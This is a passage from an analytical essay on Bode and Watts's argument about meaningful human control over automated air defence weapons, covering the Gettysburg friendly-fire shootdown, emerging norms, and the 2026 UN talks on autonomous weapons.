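Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger, compared Patriot with Aegis in *Army of None* (2018), a book that Bode and Watts also use. Both systems can fire automatically under human supervision. Scharre found that the Navy treated Aegis's automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions. Crews decide in advance which kinds of target Aegis may engage and how much it may do without them, and a physical switch can block firing. Patriot's crews in 2003 had learned to trust the machine. If Scharre is right, people's control over similar technology can vary greatly with doctrine and training.

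The *Vincennes* already had preset rules of this kind in 1988. Under one of them, the computer would label certain unidentified aircraft as enemies only if they were flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. The rule was sensible, but it made no difference because a person labelled the airliner an enemy instead. Scharre was describing a later generation of Aegis crews, who could draw on the lessons of that day.

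On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after the Houthis had attacked the strike group with drones and cruise missiles. Both crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles.

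The Navy released its inquiry on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the 152 pages describe a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account. IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was not working that night. The data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had faults. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them.

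The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was supposed to run, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. Carlson had described the same failing in himself.

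This counts against the idea that the Aegis community had solved the problem after 1988. It does not refute Scharre, whose argument depends on good training, which this crew had not had. Bode and Watts can point to the captain's "low situational awareness" and to software faults unknown to the crew. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. Yet the investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the risks. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, whereas Fogarty had judged that Rogers acted prudently. If the later inquiry is right, meaningful control was possible on the *Gettysburg*, and the Navy and its officers failed to maintain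 it. That is a more hopeful conclusion than Bode and Watts's, though there is little room for lapses on a ship that can fire at two friendly jets within about a minute.

### The cases nobody records

Some shootdowns that seem relevant involved a different kind of weapon. Bode and Watts say that their findings also represent the 1983 downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, but a Soviet warplane shot down that airliner, as the editor's note to *Reagan on Iran Air 655* (2014) mentions. The pilot may have been under pressure and poorly informed, but was not supervising an automated missile battery.

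The same confusion arose in March 2026, when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. CENTCOM (2026), in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests a missile battery. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, reported that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reported that Iranian pilots later claimed their intrusion had confused the Kuwaiti pilot.

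Bode and Watts chose their five shootdowns because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show that human control fails, and how, but not how often. Suppose crews failed to catch five false identifications. That would be half of them if there were ten in all, but one in 200 if there were 1,000. The total is hard to establish because there is usually no public inquiry when an operator looks again and holds fire.

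In all five cases someone fired at an aircraft that should have been left alone, so the selection also leaves out failures to fire at a real threat. The *Stark*'s captain had watched the Iraqi jet for an hour and chose not to engage, and 37 people died. A rule that made crews deliberate longer might have saved Flight 655, but it could also produce more losses like the *Stark*'s, and counting only mistaken launches leaves out that risk.

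To find out whether automation itself weakens control, researchers would need to compare crews that faced similar threats with different levels of automation, including crews that made the right decision. The *Sides* comes closest to offering such a comparison in these cases, but its captain faced an easier decision. Navies and armies may hold better evidence in their own records. One example became public only because the cruiser *Gettysburg* had already fired at two friendly aircraft. According to a Business Insider report on the inquiry, its crew targeted a third that night but did not fire.

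## Whether the practice has become an accepted standard

Bode and Watts also argue that decades of running air defence systems have created a norm, a shared understanding among states that the operator's reduced role is appropriate. No accident inquiry can settle this claim. If it is true, a treaty demanding human control might change little, because governments would already count a brief chance to veto as control.

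### How practice could create a norm

Scholars of international relations often trace norms to open debate, in which campaigners propose a standard, diplomats argue about it and governments adopt it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2018) thought this account left out the standards that emerge as people develop and use weapons. They called these standards procedural norms and argued that such norms often contradict the principles that governments endorse in public. For example, a navy might agree that people must decide when to use force but train its crews to let the computer fire unless they see a reason to stop it.

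Bode and Watts apply this idea to air defence. They describe a norm that took shape before the UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and that policymakers understand but do not state. Accidents led armed forces to change some tactics, but not to reconsider whether more automation was desirable.

In *Practice-based and Public-deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) studied diplomats at the talks on autonomous weapons held by a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Bode found that participants ignored existing systems, distanced themselves from them or approved of them, but did not scrutinise them.

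The 2021 report gives examples of similar attitudes. UNIDIR observed in 2017 that the international discussion had not been about weapons already long in service. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that people acquired nearly all targets in British operations. He made an exception for a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, but said a person still had to authorise the release of weapons. In the passage Bode and Watts quote, he does not explain whether "authorise" means approving each engagement or switching on automatic mode.

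### Why campaigners accepted Iron Dome and Phalanx

The clearest approval came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes autonomous weapons and wants a treaty on them. In a 2020 document answering questions about its proposals, it concluded that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons were that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. The Campaign still wanted a treaty to cover every weapon that uses sensors to select and engage targets, so it expected these systems to be subject to the requirement for meaningful human control and to meet it.

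Bode and Watts's cases weaken each of these reasons. An override is of little use to an operator who lacks the time or information to use it. Aiming at munitions does not protect people if the weapon hits the wrong object, as Patriot did twice in 2003. Yet none of the five shootdowns in the report involved Iron Dome or Phalanx. The Campaign could be right about those two systems even if its reasoning fails for Patriot, which fires much further into airspace that friendly aircraft use. A Phalanx on a ship alone at sea also poses less danger to friendly pilots than one on a ship beside an aircraft carrier.

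The Campaign's statement is useful evidence of a norm because the Campaign had no interest in defending these weapons. But the Campaign also gave its reasons in public, which does not fit the idea of a standard that spreads without discussion.

### A norm or a military necessity?

States may adopt a practice because they see no alternative, so widespread use does not prove that they think it appropriate. Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, and the United States developed Phalanx in the 1970s. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who directed the US Missile Defense Agency, said that current speeds and reaction times left "no other answer" but artificial intelligence. An officer could agree with him and still regard automatic fire as a regrettable exception.

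If necessity explains the practice, crews should take back control when the threat allows, and automatic fire should stay limited to weapons that face fast attacks. If the practice has become a norm, it is more likely to persist even when people have time to decide, and to spread to other weapons. The evidence from the shootdowns is mixed. The Air Force took firing authority away from Patriot crews in 2003, and the Navy condemned the *Gettysburg*'s decision to fire, so neither service treated a poorly informed launch as normal. But the Army had used Patriot's automatic mode in a war where friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, which necessity alone does not explain well.

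It is also doubtful that the norm is unspoken. The US Defense Department has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires special approval from senior officials for many autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding. It exempts from this approval supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they target objects rather than people.

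This exemption is better evidence of a norm than a list of response times, because it shows that officials classified a practice as acceptable. However, they did so openly. Bode and Watts could reply with the narrower, plausible claim that the directive does not specify how much time or information makes human judgement "appropriate", and that armed forces settle this in practice. To test that claim, researchers would need training materials, test criteria and interviews showing what officers in several countries consider adequate supervision. Hawley's account of officials who accepted a "warm body" at the console is such evidence for one army.

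### Which part of control matters most

Bode and Watts draw three elements of meaningful human control from a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and from the Campaign's treaty proposals:

- **Technological:** the weapon's design, including limits on the types of target, predictable behaviour and fail-safes.
- **Conditional:** limits on where, when and for how long people use it, along with measures such as exclusion zones and warnings.
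- **Decision-making:** the operator's understanding of the weapon and ability to supervise it and switch it off.

The Campaign and both organisations behind the 2020 study considered all three necessary but did not rank them. Bode and Watts put decision-making first because it concerns the moment when someone uses force. Engineers and planners work earlier and may not foresee what will happen. If the limits they set prove wrong, as Patriot's classification criteria did in Iraq, only a person who understands the situation can correct the mistake in time.

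But it is sometimes better to prevent an error earlier than to rely on the last chance to catch it. If a crew catches half of all false alarms, halving the number of alarms would prevent as many mistaken launches as training the crew to catch three-quarters rather than half. When there are only seconds to decide, better software or a clearer exclusion zone may be much easier to achieve than better judgement by the crew. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the Patriot battery had loaded the right IFF codes. The importance of each element therefore depends on the weapon and the situation, and Bode and Watts's cases are not enough to support their general ranking.

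### Applying the conditions to a six-second engagement

Bode and Watts set three conditions for control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation well enough; and be able to question the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions "hard boundaries" for developing autonomous weapons.

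The table applies them to a close-in gun that fires six seconds after detecting a target.

| Condition | What the crew can do beforehand | What remains possible in six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Learn how it ranks targets and when it makes mistakes | Recognise a familiar fault |
| Understand the situation | Check expected flights, IFF and the positions of nearby ships | Notice that a track does not fit the picture |
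| Question the machine | Agree which warning signs should make them stop it | Spot one of those signs and stop the gun |

Most of this work has to happen before the engagement. An operator who knows that a helicopter is about to land might stop the gun in time, but one surprised by a new track has almost no chance to investigate it. Because warning times vary, the same gun may meet the conditions on one day and fail them on another, so no single judgment can cover a type of weapon.

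Whether the conditions would forbid automatic mode depends on when the crew must meet them. If people must deliberate before every attack, as Bode and Watts say, a ship could not use automatic fire against a missile that appeared with only seconds to spare, which is the situation close-in guns are built for. If the crew had to meet the conditions only when switching the gun on, automatic mode could remain legal. But control would then depend largely on limits set beforehand, and there would be less reason to rank decision-making first. Bode and Watts's recommendations do not mention automatic mode or resolve this conflict, though their focus on "specific targeting situations" favours the stricter reading.

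A compromise would allow automatic fire only while the crew has a reliable picture of the surrounding airspace, and require manual approval if IFF or the data link fails. Such a rule would have barred the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado from using automatic mode. It would also leave a ship more exposed whenever that equipment failed.

### Are limits set beforehand enough?

The philosopher Nathan Wood and an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks both argue that a commander can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand on where, for how long and against what it is used, without deliberating over every shot. Few people would say that gunners have no control over where they aim an artillery shell, even though they cannot recall it once fired. Bode and Watts partly agree, writing that meaningful control involves several people at different stages of targeting.

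The ICRC, which also wants a treaty, favours one such limit. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A missile is always a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers for an hour may return to ordinary use before the weapon strikes it. Missile defence systems therefore fit this proposal better than almost any other autonomous weapon.

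Bode and Watts answer that limits set by people can still work in unpredictable ways. A rule about permitted targets works only if the weapon can recognise them, and Patriot misidentified the Tornado as a missile. The ICRC also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but this would not have protected the Tornado's crew either.

This is a good reason not to rely on target types alone. It is a weaker objection to limits on time and place, which can keep friendly aircraft away from a weapon even when it cannot recognise them. It also does not show that an operator who had only the same screen would have done better.

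### Beyond air defence

Bode and Watts recommended that researchers study other weapons already in use, and did so themselves in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). Loitering munitions fly over an area until they or their operators find a target, then dive into it. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types and examined their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They found growing uncertainty about how people controlled particular attacks, and raised concerns about the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas.

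These weapons are a better test of the norm argument because an attacker, unlike a ship under fire, can often wait. If armed forces accept equally brief supervision in both cases, the speed of incoming missiles can't be the whole explanation. But uncertainty about control doesn't prove that operators lack it. Jamming gives armed forces another practical reason to add autonomy, since it can cut the link between a munition and its operator.

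*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), by Anna Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, extends the argument to software that helps people choose targets and discusses American, Israeli and Ukrainian examples. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that such systems distribute agency between people and machines. A person may formally make every decision and still depend on information that software has selected.

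This work strengthens the case that a human decision is not enough by itself. It does less to show that air defence set the precedent, because over-trust in machines could produce similar problems in all three technologies even if none had influenced the others. To show that it did, researchers would need evidence that officials or designers borrowed their idea of adequate control from air defence.

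### What states agreed in 2026

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, although the existing law of armed conflict applies to them. On 4 September 2026, the CCW expert group adopted by consensus a report setting out elements of a possible agreement, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties.

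The definition appears to cover many existing air defence systems. Shortly before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch explained that the definition depended on what a weapon was capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A weapon counts if people give it a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to engage. In den Bosch did not mention air defence, but a Phalanx that picks out incoming missiles in automatic mode seems to fit, and its defensive purpose would not exempt it.

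There may be an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. A naval officer who switches on a gun against a particular salvo could try to rely on this exception, but that would be harder if the gun had been on for hours, set to fire at anything that met its criteria. Falling within the definition would not make a weapon illegal, but the proposed requirements would apply to it.

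Those requirements are looser than Bode and Watts's conditions. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed draft measures under which only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters, and people could deactivate it. An operator who can deactivate a weapon has a veto but may lack the time or understanding to use it. The ICRC noted that the July draft also required realistic testing and predictable, reliable and explainable weapons. These measures mostly concern the technological element.

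The wording on understanding changed during the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch said that understanding was "difficult to ensure", so the revised draft required only that it be possible. Bode and Watts would require the operator to understand the system, but under the revised wording a state might comply by providing a clear manual, even if a hurried or poorly trained crew had never absorbed it.

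Other provisions disappeared. Under the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states were to refrain from making or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law of armed conflict. The day before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations rejected treaty language. An earlier draft had also contained the limit to objects that are military by nature. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply clearly to both. In the later phrase, "control and human judgment", "human" applies only to judgement. Neither phrase includes "meaningful", and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event in Geneva about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

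Bode and Watts's influence on the text is hard to establish. Some provisions resemble their recommendations, but the 2020 study and the Campaign had already proposed predictability and a way to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC's August paper cites the ICRC's own work, UN documents and earlier drafts, but not Bode and Watts. Bode and Watts also asked states to reveal how they operate existing systems and open those practices to scrutiny, but In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements contains no such commitment.

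States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye said the text created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. It added that weapons could still act autonomously within limits a person had authorised, including for self-protection. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and wanted the conference to begin negotiations on a protocol.

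On 21 November 2026, the review conference agreed to continue talks for two years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but it did not commit to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed treaty negotiations, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome.

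The Turkish and Russian positions make Bode and Watts's argument stronger than it was in 2021. If states agree that weapons need human control but each decides what form it takes, their armed forces can cite what they already do as human control. A navy could present a six-second veto this way, even if no diplomat had agreed that six seconds was enough.
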